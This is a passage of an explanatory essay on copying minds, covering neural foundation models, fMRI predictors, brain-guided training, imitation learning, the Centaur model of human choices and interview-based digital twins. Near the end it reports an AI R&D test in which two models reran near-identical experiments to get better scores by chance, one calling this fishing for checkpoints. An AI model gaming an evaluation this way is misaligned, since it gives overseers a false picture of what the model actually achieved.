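In the basic procedure, researchers show an animal a film and record its neurons while it watches. They feed the same film to a network, compare the activity it predicts with the recording, and adjust the network to reduce the error. An hour with one mouse provides too little data to learn how vision works, so they pool recordings from many mice. No two mice have matching neurons, so the network has a large part that is the same for all the mice, which turns the film into general visual features, and a small part that the researchers fit to each animal.

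Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, built such a network from recordings of about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice. (A foundation model is a large network, trained on a lot of varied data, that people can adapt to new tasks.) One module uses the mouse's eye movements to work out its view of the screen. Another uses its running and the size of its pupils as signs of how alert it is. The shared core combines these into visual features, and a readout predicts each neuron's activity from the features at one place in the picture:

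predicted activity of neuron i = w₁h₁(pᵢ, t) + w₂h₂(pᵢ, t) + … + w₅₁₂h₅₁₂(pᵢ, t)

Here pᵢ is the place in the picture that neuron i responds to, each h is the strength of one feature there at time t, and each neuron has its own 512 weights w.

The researchers trained the core on eight of the mice, using more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons. Then they froze it and fitted only the other modules to new mice. They scored each model by the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, divided by the highest correlation that the noise in the recordings allows. With the shared core, a model needed less than 30 minutes of video from a new mouse to score above 0.65 on a typical neuron. Models trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour.

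The advantage also held for pictures unlike the training videos, such as flashing dots and drifting striped patches. For the stripes, the models with the shared core reached 0.55 after 16 minutes of ordinary video, while those without it again needed more than an hour. Many neurons in the visual cortex prefer lines at a particular angle. For the 11% with the strongest preferences, the model typically predicted the preferred angle to within 4 degrees.

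The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* gives a plausible reason why one core can serve many brains: neurons act in collective patterns that are much the same from one individual to another, and researchers can find these patterns from quite different samples of neurons.

The weights also contain some information about anatomy, although the network's training data included none. Wang and colleagues predicted which of four visual areas a neuron was in from its 512 weights with 68% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance. For 11 cell types, the figures were 32% and 9%. Other researchers found that the weights help predict which neurons connect, even after accounting for the distance between them. That could help a connectome project, but no one could reconstruct a wiring diagram from the weights.

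A model like this could also help researchers check an emulated mouse against an original that died in the scan. They could train the model on the living mouse, then later run it on new films and compare its predictions with the emulation's responses. This check would be limited, because the model covers only part of the visual system, and only while the mouse passively watches a screen. Stanford's *The Enigma Project* describes a larger effort, with networks of about a billion parameters that learn from what an animal sees, how its neurons respond and what it does.

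### Predicting human brain scans

Nobody can record tens of thousands of single neurons in a healthy person, so models of the human brain mostly predict fMRI scans. The most ambitious so far is TRIBE v2, which Meta released in March 2026. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team trained it on about 450 hours of scans from 25 people who watched films or listened to stories. They tested it on 695 other people, with about an hour of scans each. Existing AI models turn the video, sound and words into features, and TRIBE learns to predict the brain's responses from those features. Much of its information about films therefore comes from the AI models rather than the scans.

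An earlier version won the 2025 Algonauts competition, in which 263 teams predicted brain responses to films. Each doubling of the recording time increased accuracy by about the same amount, and accuracy was still rising when all the available data had been used.

In the cleanest set of scans, TRIBE's predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the average response of people it had never seen. That is about twice the median participant's correlation with the average, so the model was a better guide to the average response than a typical person's scan. This is useful to a psychologist planning an experiment, but less so to anyone who wants to copy the accountant, because averaging removes whatever is peculiar to her. The researchers could also adapt the model to one person with up to an hour of that person's scans. It then did two to four times as well as a simple linear model trained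 on that person alone, though an hour is very little data for a linear model.

D'Ascoli and colleagues also used TRIBE to repeat classic experiments without volunteers. It correctly predicted which areas of cortex respond most to faces, places, bodies and written words.

An object on the left of the screen mainly excites the right side of a person's visual cortex, and neighbouring points in the picture excite neighbouring points in the brain. In an independent audit, *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model*, Strawa (2026) showed TRIBE the checkerboard wedges and rings that researchers use to map this layout in people. The model predicted no difference between left and right and no map of the angles around the centre of gaze. The correlation with the human map was −0.02, whereas the same analysis almost perfectly recovered (0.997) a map that Strawa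 had planted in a test model.

This is probably because TRIBE averages its video features over the whole picture, which discards information about where things are. The mouse model keeps a position for every neuron, and those positions reproduce the layout of the mouse's visual cortex. TRIBE also lacked the map of sound frequencies found in the auditory cortex, which is harder to explain because TRIBE doesn't average its audio features in a comparable way.

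TRIBE did much better on motion. Of the 1% of points on the cortex where it predicted the strongest preference for moving dots, 22% fell within a known motion area that occupies only 0.42% of the cortex. The share dropped to 10.7% when Strawa removed a silent soundtrack from the videos, although no human viewer would notice the change.

A model can therefore predict responses to films very well and still fail to reproduce one of the oldest findings about the visual cortex. Neuroscientists disagree about how much such models can explain. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that more data will keep improving the models. It also describes a published debate between Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault about whether good predictions will reveal how brains work, and whether understanding brains also requires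 a model of the body. The audit gives the sceptics some support, but it also shows how to make progress, since Strawa could find the fault only because there was a model to test.

### Rewarding a network for resembling a brain

Recordings can also shape AI systems built for other purposes. In brain-guided training, engineers train a network on its usual task and at the same time penalise it for representing things differently from a brain:

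total error = task error + λ × mismatch with the brain

The constant λ sets how much weight training gives to resembling the brain. For an image classifier, engineers measure the mismatch by comparing activity in one of its internal layers with the brain activity of people who saw the same pictures.

Researchers hope that training on brain recordings will correct a weakness of image classifiers. An attacker can change a picture of a panda so slightly that a person would hardly notice, and a network that had recognised the panda will confidently label it as something else. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) reports on classifiers guided by seven successive areas of the human visual pathway. This guidance made the classifiers more resistant to such attacks, and the later areas, which respond to more complex features, helped more than the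 first one, V1.

The controls are the most convincing evidence. Networks guided by random signals, or by real brain responses paired with the wrong pictures, didn't do as well. The benefit must therefore depend on how the brain responds to particular pictures, not just on giving the network an extra task. But beating the controls doesn't make a classifier safe to use, because a stronger attack might still defeat all the classifiers.

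Conversely, making a network harder to fool doesn't seem to make it more like a primate brain. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared recordings from two visual areas in macaques with nine networks that engineers had made robust by training them on doctored pictures, without brain data. Their similarity score was 0.27, slightly lower than that of ordinary networks. A network's robustness is therefore poor evidence that it sees as people do.

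Training language models on brain recordings is called brain-tuning. Researchers adjust a trained model so that its internal representations better match brain activity recorded during a natural task (Toneva, 2026, *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*).

In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) make the broader case for borrowing from brains, arguing that people are an attractive model for safe AI because they cope with new kinds of situations, explore the world safely and understand what others mean. The experiments on doctored pictures are relevant only to the first of these abilities, and only in a narrow way.

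Brain data is also scarce. If all 1,100 hours of scans in the TRIBE project had been of people listening to speech at 150 words a minute, they would have covered about 10 million words. Companies train language models on trillions of words. Developers are therefore more likely to use brain recordings to adjust models already trained on text and video than to replace that training.

### Stanford's digital brain

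On 2 November 2026, Stanford University announced the Stanford Digital Brain Project, a plan to record about 14,000 hours of brain activity from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours per person, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The total would be more than twelve times that for TRIBE. The venture capitalist Mark Stevens, Mary Stevens and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai are funding the project, but Stanford would not disclose the amount.

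The team will scan participants with a powerful fMRI machine, which locates brain activity to about a millimetre but is slow, and a wearable helmet that measures the magnetic fields of neurons' currents, which is accurate to a millisecond but poor at showing where the activity is. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) lists ten rounds of experiments. In the first, people will watch and listen to scenes, make judgements from memory and describe what they experienced. The team will test the model on conditions it hasn't seen, on other laboratories' data and against simpler models, and will share the data and models freely with researchers.

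The boldest part of the plan is a hypothesis the institute calls super-resolution. It proposes that a model trained to match both kinds of scan and people's behaviour will reveal brain activity in finer detail than either scanner can measure, perhaps as fine as electrodes inside the brain can record. But like the Fudan simulation, the model could match the scans and still be wrong about individual neurons. The two scans also take place one after the other, so they never capture the same moment. The team could test the hypothesis on surgical patients by comparing the model's predictions with recordings from electrodes.

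The Transmitter reports that questions remain about the project's scientific usefulness and its feasibility. As of 11 November, recruitment had not started because the team was still waiting for ethics board approval (Chan, 2026, *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*).

The term "digital twin" also overstates what Stanford plans to build. University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* defines a digital twin brain as a model built from one person's brain and updated with new measurements. Stanford's would be a general model based on about 100 people. Shailee Jain, who builds similar models at the University of California, San Francisco, wrote in UCSF Magazine that a twin of one individual's brain might be possible in 20 to 50 years.

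### What a speech implant transcribes

A speech implant works in the opposite direction, from brain activity to words. Jain's laboratory, led by the neurosurgeon Edward Chang, has used such implants to restore communication to paralysed people who can't speak. The electrodes usually lie over areas that control the lips, tongue, jaw and larynx. When the patient tries to speak, a network turns the activity there into text or a synthetic voice. Each patient first has to supply a lot of training data, but Jain hopes a model trained on many people's brain recordings would let an implant work from the first day.

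These devices mainly transcribe attempted speech. Researchers have had some success with words that people only imagine saying, and others have used brain scans to reconstruct the gist of a story someone was hearing or a picture they were looking at. None of these methods produces a transcript of thought. If the accountant felt that a set of figures was wrong and tried to say so, an implant might produce the sentence "these figures are wrong", but not the thirty years of experience that made her suspicious, which she couldn't put into words herself.

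### Extending a brain until little of it is left

A proposal posted on an internet forum would use implants to copy a person gradually. Surgeons would connect electrodes in the brain to an artificial network, which would learn to predict what nearby neurons were about to do and send its predictions back as electrical stimulation. If the predictions were useful, the brain would learn to rely on them, as it might on extra tissue. Engineers would then enlarge the network until it did most of the brain's processing, and moving the rest of the person to a computer might then be a fairly small step. Unlike Moravec's surgeon, who copied each clump of neurons before removing it, nobody would have to map the neurons, and the network would grow alongside them.

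The paper calls the idea highly speculative and notes that it wasn't written by neuroscientists. The most obvious difficulty is scale. The proposal assumes electrodes that reach 3,000 neurons, which is realistic today, but a human brain has 86 billion, or about 29 million times as many. The number of neurons reached would have to double 25 times to cover them all.

The paper replies that the electrodes needn't reach every neuron, because the brain and the network would learn together, and the brain could learn to send the most useful information through the few connections available. This is a reasonable argument that the network could usefully extend the brain, but a much weaker one that it could replace the brain, since the network could learn only from activity that reached the electrodes. If the accountant's own neurons later died, the memory of the tricky tax case from 2009 might well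 be lost.

Training would also be slow. The proposal's rough guess is that the network would need as much data as the language model GPT-3, which learned from about 570 gigabytes of text. Reading 3,000 neurons ten times a second, at one bit per reading, yields 30,000 bits a second. By the proposal's own figures, collecting the data would therefore take about five years of continuous recording, not the 17 years it gives. Starting from a network already trained on internet text would be quicker, but the proposal raises the concern that this could distort how the person thinks.

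Writing to the brain is even harder. The proposal cites existing systems that can both read and stimulate the brain, but they have only 128 electrodes. The brain may also take a long time to make sense of the new signals. Adults typically take about four months to learn braille, and people wearing a wristband that turns sounds into vibrations took a month to tell three sounds apart with 70% accuracy. The proposal suggests a much cheaper first experiment that needs no surgery: linking two artificial networks and counting how many connections the second needs before it improves the first.

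## Learning from what people write and do

Surgeons can put electrodes into very few people, but billions of people have already written down some of what they think. Language models learn from that writing by practising one task, which is to guess the next word of a text from the words before it. (The units are really tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words.) Engineers measure how badly a model guesses with a formula called the loss:

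L = −(1/N) × [ln p(w₁) + ln p(w₂ | w₁) + … + ln p(w_N | all earlier words)]

N is the number of words, and each p is the probability the model gave to the word the writer used. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make L smaller.

Suppose the accountant has typed "These figures don't" and her next word is "add". If the model gave "add" a probability of 50%, the word contributes 0.69 to the sum. If the model gave it 1%, the word contributes 4.6. Now suppose 70% of people who type those three words continue with "add" and 30% with "balance". A model that gives "add" a 90% chance has an average loss of 0.76. A model that gives it 70% has a loss of 0.61, and no other probability gives a lower loss. So the loss is lowest when the model writes what people write, as often as they write it, including their common mistakes.

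The earlier words in a text contain clues about who wrote it. After three paragraphs of an audit report, a model will predict the sort of sentence an auditor would write next. A model that imitates people in general can therefore also imitate a particular kind of person and, with enough records, one named person.

### What writing keeps of a thought

Suppose an accountant writes in a memo that a client's sales rose 4% while its unpaid invoices rose 30%, and the next word is "so". A model will predict the rest of the sentence better if it has learned something of how accountants reason about unpaid invoices. Microsoft's *Extending Human Intelligence Through AI* argues more generally that language already contains structures of human understanding, which models learn and then extend.

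In that sense a language model transcribes the part of human thought that people put into words. But the accountant's memo may not include all her reasons. She may have checked the invoices because the client seemed nervous on the phone, then left that out because it would look odd in a memo. Training compares the model's output only with the written words, so the model simulates her writing and many other people's.

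### Copying actions, and how mistakes add up

Imitation learning applies the same idea to actions. Engineers record what a demonstrator does in each situation and train a network to do the same. The simplest form is behaviour cloning, which is much like next-word prediction with actions in place of words.

The copy's own actions determine which situation it faces next. If it enters an invoice twice, it will see a ledger that the accountant's records may never have contained, because she doesn't make that mistake. It is then more likely to make another mistake.

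Suppose that closing the month's books takes T = 100 steps, and that at each step the copy has a chance e = 0.001 of going wrong. In the worst case, it gets every later step wrong as well. A mistake at the first step then spoils 100 steps, while a mistake at the last step spoils one. The expected number of spoiled steps is about

0.001 × (100 + 99 + … + 1) = 0.001 × 5,050 ≈ 5.

If each mistake spoiled only its own step, the figure would be e × T = 0.1. The sum instead grows with the square of T, so doubling the job to 200 steps would nearly quadruple the number of spoiled steps. Ross and Bagnell analysed the problem in 2010 and gave a simpler upper limit of e × T², which is 10 here. The spoiled steps are concentrated in about one job in ten, where the copy typically ruins half the work. It makes no mistakes in the other nine.

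*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the squared growth to the learner's inability to recover from mistakes, which suggests having the demonstrator show it how. In DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, engineers first train a copy on the accountant's records and let it do the job. She then looks at the situations it got into, including those caused by its mistakes, and says what she would have done in each. The engineers add her answers to the data, train the copy again and repeat the process. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes these steps as a standard method for robots.

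This helps more when mistakes can be corrected. If recovering from one takes at most μ steps, the number of spoiled steps falls from the order of e × T² to the order of μ × e × T, according to bounds that *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) reviews. With μ = 3, that is 3 × 0.001 × 100 = 0.3 spoiled steps instead of 5. But if the copy has sent money to a fraudster, her advice about the next step won't bring it back. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that in the worst case DAgger can do no better than plain cloning.

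Practical results are also mixed. *A Survey of Deep Network Solutions for Learning Control in Robotics* (2016) describes a block-stacking task in which plain cloning did as well as DAgger. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) suggests that some of the gains people credit to DAgger may be unrelated to the length of the task.

Learning by imitation can be harder for robots than for office software because robots' movements vary smoothly. For such systems, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) finds that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the system is stable. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations avoid this. A good accountant's ordinary working day may therefore make poor training material, because little goes wrong in it.

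### Recording the thinking as well

A log of mouse clicks records that the accountant opened an old invoice, but not why. If the copy also learned her reasons, it might be able to handle an invoice unlike any in the log.

In November 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, offered $200,000 in prizes for the first pieces of a dataset of this kind and set aside another $1 million for anyone who could produce the data at scale. Under the plan, called the Visible Thoughts Project, writers would play text adventure games and note what the narrator was thinking before each passage. MIRI hoped that a model trained on these notes would produce readable thoughts of its own.

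Hu and Clune tested a related idea in *Thought Cloning* (2023). One part of their network learns to predict the demonstrator's next thought, and another learns to predict the action that follows from it. As in brain-guided training, the network is penalised for both errors, and a constant sets their relative weight. In a simple simulated world where the task was to find and move objects, this network learned faster than one that copied only actions, and its advantage grew on tasks less like those in training. But the thoughts came from a program that could already solve the tasks and described its plans in English. The experiment is therefore good evidence that learning from accurate plans helps, but weaker evidence that learning from what people say they are thinking would help too.

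Psychologists have long asked people to think aloud while they solve problems. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025) aims to make this practical with many more people. *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (2026) uses what people say, along with the choices they make, in an automated search for models of how they decide.

Having a language model invent the reports would be cheaper, but in one study the invented remarks were too coherent, too wordy and too confident. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) compared them with what real students said while working with a tutoring program. The model continued from a student's previous remark, in some cases with the problem and the tutor's feedback added. Leaving out the accountant's hesitations would lose much of what a machine needs to learn her judgement.

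AI companies have since gotten models to write out their reasoning in another way, largely by rewarding them for correct answers.

### Centaur

Psychology experiments are convenient for comparing a behavioural copy with people, because researchers control the choices participants face and record every answer. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, gathered 160 experiments into a dataset called Psych-101. It contains 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people, who did tasks such as memorising lists of words or working out which of two slot machines paid better.

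The researchers wrote out each person's session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw, what they chose and what happened. They trained Llama 3.1, a Meta language model with 70 billion parameters, to predict the choices, and named the result Centaur. They left the original parameters unchanged and trained a small added set, equal to 0.15% of the total. Only the people's choices counted towards the loss. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

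Centaur's average loss per choice was 0.44 for participants it had never seen, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for specialised models from psychology. This means Centaur typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that the comparison puts the specialised models at a disadvantage, because psychologists usually fit them to one person at a time.

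Centaur also did well on some tasks that weren't in its training data. It was trained on a game in which spaceships search for treasure, and it still predicted people's choices when magic carpets replaced the spaceships. It also predicted choices among three slot machines after training on games with two, and it kept its advantage over Llama on logic questions, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data. In another study, people had found it easier to predict other people's moves in economic games than an artificial player's. Centaur likewise predicted the humans' moves more accurately, at 64% compared with 35% for the artificial player.

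Some psychologists found it easy to make Centaur behave unlike a person. Jeffrey Bowers of the University of Bristol reported that it could recall up to 256 digits, while people manage about seven, and that it could be prompted to react in a millisecond, according to a news article on Kritik Bakis, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025). Centaur lacks a brain's limits on memory and speed, so it stays within human limits only where it learned to from its training data.

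Another criticism is that Centaur might not be doing the tasks at all. People often repeat or alternate their choices, so a model could guess the next choice from the previous ones. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took the four tasks on which Centaur did best and replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time. Centaur largely ignored the order and still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models did. On two of the four tasks, it beat them even when it saw only the earlier choices. It did worse in all these conditions than with the full text, so it was using some of the text that had been removed.

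A broader test suggests that the shortcut explains only a small part of the success. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained smaller models on Psych-101 and removed parts of the text in 27 experiments. They scored the performance that remained on a scale where 1 is the model's full performance and 0 is random guessing.

| What the model could read | Score |
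|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| The layout and the choices, with vague phrases for what people saw and the results | −0.12 |
| The choices alone, with minimal instructions | −0.26 |

So the models depended heavily on what the participants had seen and been told, as the participants presumably did too. The negative scores probably exaggerate this dependence, because text full of phrases like "a shape" is unlike anything in the training data, which may have caused some of the drop. Oh and Gobet also found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of Centaur on new participants in familiar experiments. Larger models were clearly better only on unfamiliar experiments.

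The most damaging criticism for anyone who hopes to replace a person with such a model is that it can behave unlike a person when it runs by itself. In the usual test, the model predicts one choice, then is given the person's actual choice before predicting the next. Namazova and colleagues instead had Centaur act on its own earlier choices. They used two slot machines that swapped odds after 50 of 100 rounds. People notice the swap within several rounds and change machines. Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never changed machines.

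They explain how this can happen with a rule that repeats the last choice. The rule predicts people fairly well, because people mostly stay with one machine, and it is wrong only when they switch. When it has to repeat its own choices instead of a person's, it never switches. During prediction, the person's real choices corrected the model at each step, much as the accountant corrects a copy in DAgger.

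Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play a different slot machine game unaided, and it earned about as many points on average as people did (54 against 53). Namazova and colleagues ran the same game and looked at how Centaur's choices changed as the game went on. People explore more when they have more turns left to use what they learn, but Centaur didn't, even though its average score was close to theirs.

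*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects to calling Centaur a model of cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms of thought and could fit any behaviour with some statistical regularity. Marcel Binz, who led the work on Centaur, told The New York Times that it doesn't yet offer a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box", but could serve as a benchmark for such theories. Oh and Gobet take a similar view. A model like Centaur shows roughly how much of people's behaviour in an experiment is predictable, and so how much a theory fails to predict. Centaur's makers had not answered Live Science's questions about a later critique by the time it published its article.

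Their paper *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) does bear on the charge of overfitting. They assembled a larger dataset, Psych-201, with 208,000 participants. On Psych-201 tasks that Centaur had never seen, its extra training again improved its predictions, by 0.28 standard deviations on average. This supports the claim that Centaur generalises, but it doesn't address the failures in unaided play.

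Even so, Centaur may be useful to psychologists. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used it to simulate 25 participants in each of fifty experiments, while AI agents developed theories from the results. The researchers then tested the theories on ten experiments with real people and found that theories from simulated data can also apply to humans.

Many researchers use chatbots as stand-ins for people, but Psych-201 also found that, in nearly every comparison, chatbots predicted people less well than the raw language models they were made from. The average effect was small, but it rose from 0.02 standard deviations in one older generation of the Qwen models to 0.16 in a recent one. Companies make a chatbot by training a raw model further to follow instructions and reason correctly. People rely on rules of thumb and make characteristic errors, and training for correct answers may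 remove these habits from the model. Telling a model a participant's age, nationality and questionnaire answers hardly improved its predictions of that individual.

### Abilities that nobody demonstrated

Most of the accountant's clients would rather have an assistant that gets the tax right than one that makes human errors. Engineers pursue that accuracy through reinforcement learning. They let a model attempt a task many times and train it to do more of whatever earned a reward, so it can find methods that no person showed it. In 2017, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself, and it beat an earlier version that had started from human games.

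In mathematics a program can check a proof, so a model doesn't need a person to tell it whether it has succeeded. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard optimisation problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. Nobody could have demonstrated either solution, because nobody knew one. These proofs are strong evidence against the claim in Microsoft's essay that models can't generate genuinely new relations between concepts.

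People still posed the problems and wrote the mathematics that the models had learned from. Training on human writing also makes early successes likely enough for reinforcement learning, which needs some successes to reward. In 10,000 attempts, a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries will succeed about ten times, while one that solves it once in a billion tries will almost certainly never succeed.

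Oh and Gobet doubt that reinforcement learning will reveal new mechanisms of human thought, because they think it mainly shifts probability between behaviours that the model already has. Even if they are right, the model could still produce many new proofs, because a hundred steps that a mathematician might have written can form an argument that no mathematician has written.

Models can also write their own training data, but a model that learns only from its own output gradually forgets rare things. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions an obscure accounting fraud, and a model that mentions it at the same rate writes 1,000 new documents. The chance that none mentions the fraud is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. A successor trained only on those documents might never learn of it, and each later generation would lose more. Engineers can keep the human documents in the training data, and they can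 discard code and proofs that fail a check. But no program can check a hunch about a nervous client, which may take years to prove right or wrong. AI companies still pay professionals to write examples and grade answers, particularly for work that relies on such judgments.

Models have recently become better at learning from their own practice. The research group Epoch AI has them play a complicated board game, Earthborne Rangers, over and over. In July 2026 Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found little evidence that they learned from experience. Three newer models have since improved substantially over ten games, as Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*.

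People would matter even less if AI could also invent better ways to train AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this that Epoch AI published in October. Epoch AI's researchers chose a technique that people had recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They asked two models that had never seen the technique, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent something as good. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time.

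Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after the researchers allowed for how much its method slowed training. It seems to have done this by copying older techniques. Fable's method didn't help at all. Both models reran almost identical experiments until they got a better score by chance. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models that already knew the human technique did better but still couldn't fully match it, so part of the difficulty was carrying out the idea.

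Other tests gave mixed results. When the company Prime Intellect let several models do research without internet access, none produced a fundamentally new method. But *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* credits Fable 5 with real innovations in a contest to train an image classifier quickly, while two older models mostly adjusted settings. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol handled the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt.

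Epoch's result concerns one technique and two models that newer ones have already overtaken, so it is weak evidence about how long AI research will need people. It is still surprising compared with the proofs. One likely reason for the difference is that feedback on proofs is more reliable. A proof checker rejects a wrong proof however many times a model submits it. The score from a training run varies by chance, so a model that tries often enough will eventually get a good score without having discovered anything.

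## Copying a particular person from interviews and records

The Psych-201 results suggest that knowing the accountant's age and nationality would hardly help a language model predict her choices. A digital twin is a behavioural copy of one particular person, made from a much fuller record, such as a long interview, several hundred survey answers, or years of messages and documents.

The simplest method is to put the record in the model's context, the text it reads before it replies, followed by a new question and an instruction to answer as that person would. The model's parameters stay the same, so one model can be the accountant's twin in one conversation and her brother's in the next. Adding a new fact about her takes seconds. The alternative is fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the parameters. Fine-tuning can teach a model how people's records relate to their answers,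 but one person supplies few examples. Researchers have therefore fine-tuned models on many people at once and still put the individual's record in the context.

### Two hours with an AI interviewer

Park, Zou and colleagues built twins of 1,052 American adults for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each person for their life story and their views on social issues. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated the survey, the test and the games.

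The researchers removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview. The transcripts still contained explicit answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions, and a basis for inferring answers to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

The first version of the study used the model GPT-4o and became known for its 85% accuracy figure. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this figure is normalised, meaning that the twins' accuracy is divided by how accurately people repeat their own answers two weeks later. People's answers vary because they misread questions, change their minds, or never had a firm view. If the accountant contradicts herself on one question in five, it seems unfair to expect her twin to match every answer.

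The team has since rerun the study with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model. Participants repeated their own survey answers 79.5% of the time, so an interview twin that predicts those answers correctly 69.4% of the time has a normalised accuracy of 87% (69.4 / 79.5).

| Source of the prediction | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The group's most common answer, every time | 59.3% | 75% |
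| Twin given only demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Twin given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twin given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Normalised accuracy overstates how well the twins capture individual people, because giving everyone the same answer already scores 75%. A better measure is how much of the gap between that baseline and the person's own consistency a twin closes. The interview twins closed half of it (10.1 of 20.2 percentage points), and the twins with both kinds of record closed two-thirds. Demographics provided almost none of this gain.

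A person's own consistency isn't a strict upper limit on a twin's accuracy either. Suppose the accountant answers yes to a question on nine days out of ten. Her answers on any two days will match 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but a twin that always answers yes will match her 90% of the time, which gives it a normalised accuracy of about 110% (90/82).

A smaller open model in this study, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 69.0% with the interview and survey answers in its context and 75.2% after fine-tuning. But the fine-tuning data included other participants' answers to the test questions, and no such answers would exist for a new question. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a model on 500 examples and got 69.6%, slightly worse than the 71.7% it got by putting the record in the context.

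Longer interviews seem to improve accuracy only slightly. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell from 69.4% to 67.1%. With bullet-point summaries, which removed the person's way of speaking, it was 68.7%. After designing the study and collecting the data, three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people.

### A harder test

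Park's interviews are not public, so other researchers can't build twins from them. Toubia and colleagues published a dataset that anyone can use. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and finances, which took each person almost two and a half hours. Their twins were 71.7% accurate on questions they hadn't seen, compared with 81.7% for people repeating their own answers. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalised accuracy of about 88%, but random guessing was 59.2% accurate, partly because the measure gives credit for near misses.

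Much the same group then gave the twins a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), inviting the participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The researchers measured accuracy and correlation, which shows whether the people who gave higher answers had twins that did too.

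| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with answers picked at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The long record made no significant difference to accuracy compared with demographics alone. It improved the correlation, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people (0.197² ≈ 0.04). The first version of Park and colleagues' paper reported much higher correlations because it compared each person with their twin across many questions. A twin can do well on that measure by giving the answers most people give.

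The twins were also too much alike, with answers that varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those of twins built from demographics alone than to those of the person it copied. The twins were more accurate for people who were educated, well off and politically moderate. Their answers expressed more trust in other people, and more comfort with algorithms that screen job applicants, than the answers of the people they copied.

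The twins were also too rational and too well informed. When Toubia and colleagues asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8% of the twins gave the correct answer, 54. In another question, a vaccine with a 5% risk of death protected against a flu with a 10% risk. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of their twins did.

The records probably account for some of the weakness. Peng and colleagues gave the same records to a conventional statistical program and trained it on up to 650 other participants' answers to each new question, but its correlation stayed below 0.29. Five hundred answers about someone's personality and finances may not help much in predicting which article they would share.

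### What newer models changed

Peng and colleagues also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but their best correlation was 0.232, from the older GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off. The rerun with Opus 5.5 looks better. Twins with both an interview and survey answers agreed with the person they copied 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time, so they were recognisably individual. The spread of their answers was 87% of the human spread, compared with 70% for demographic twins.

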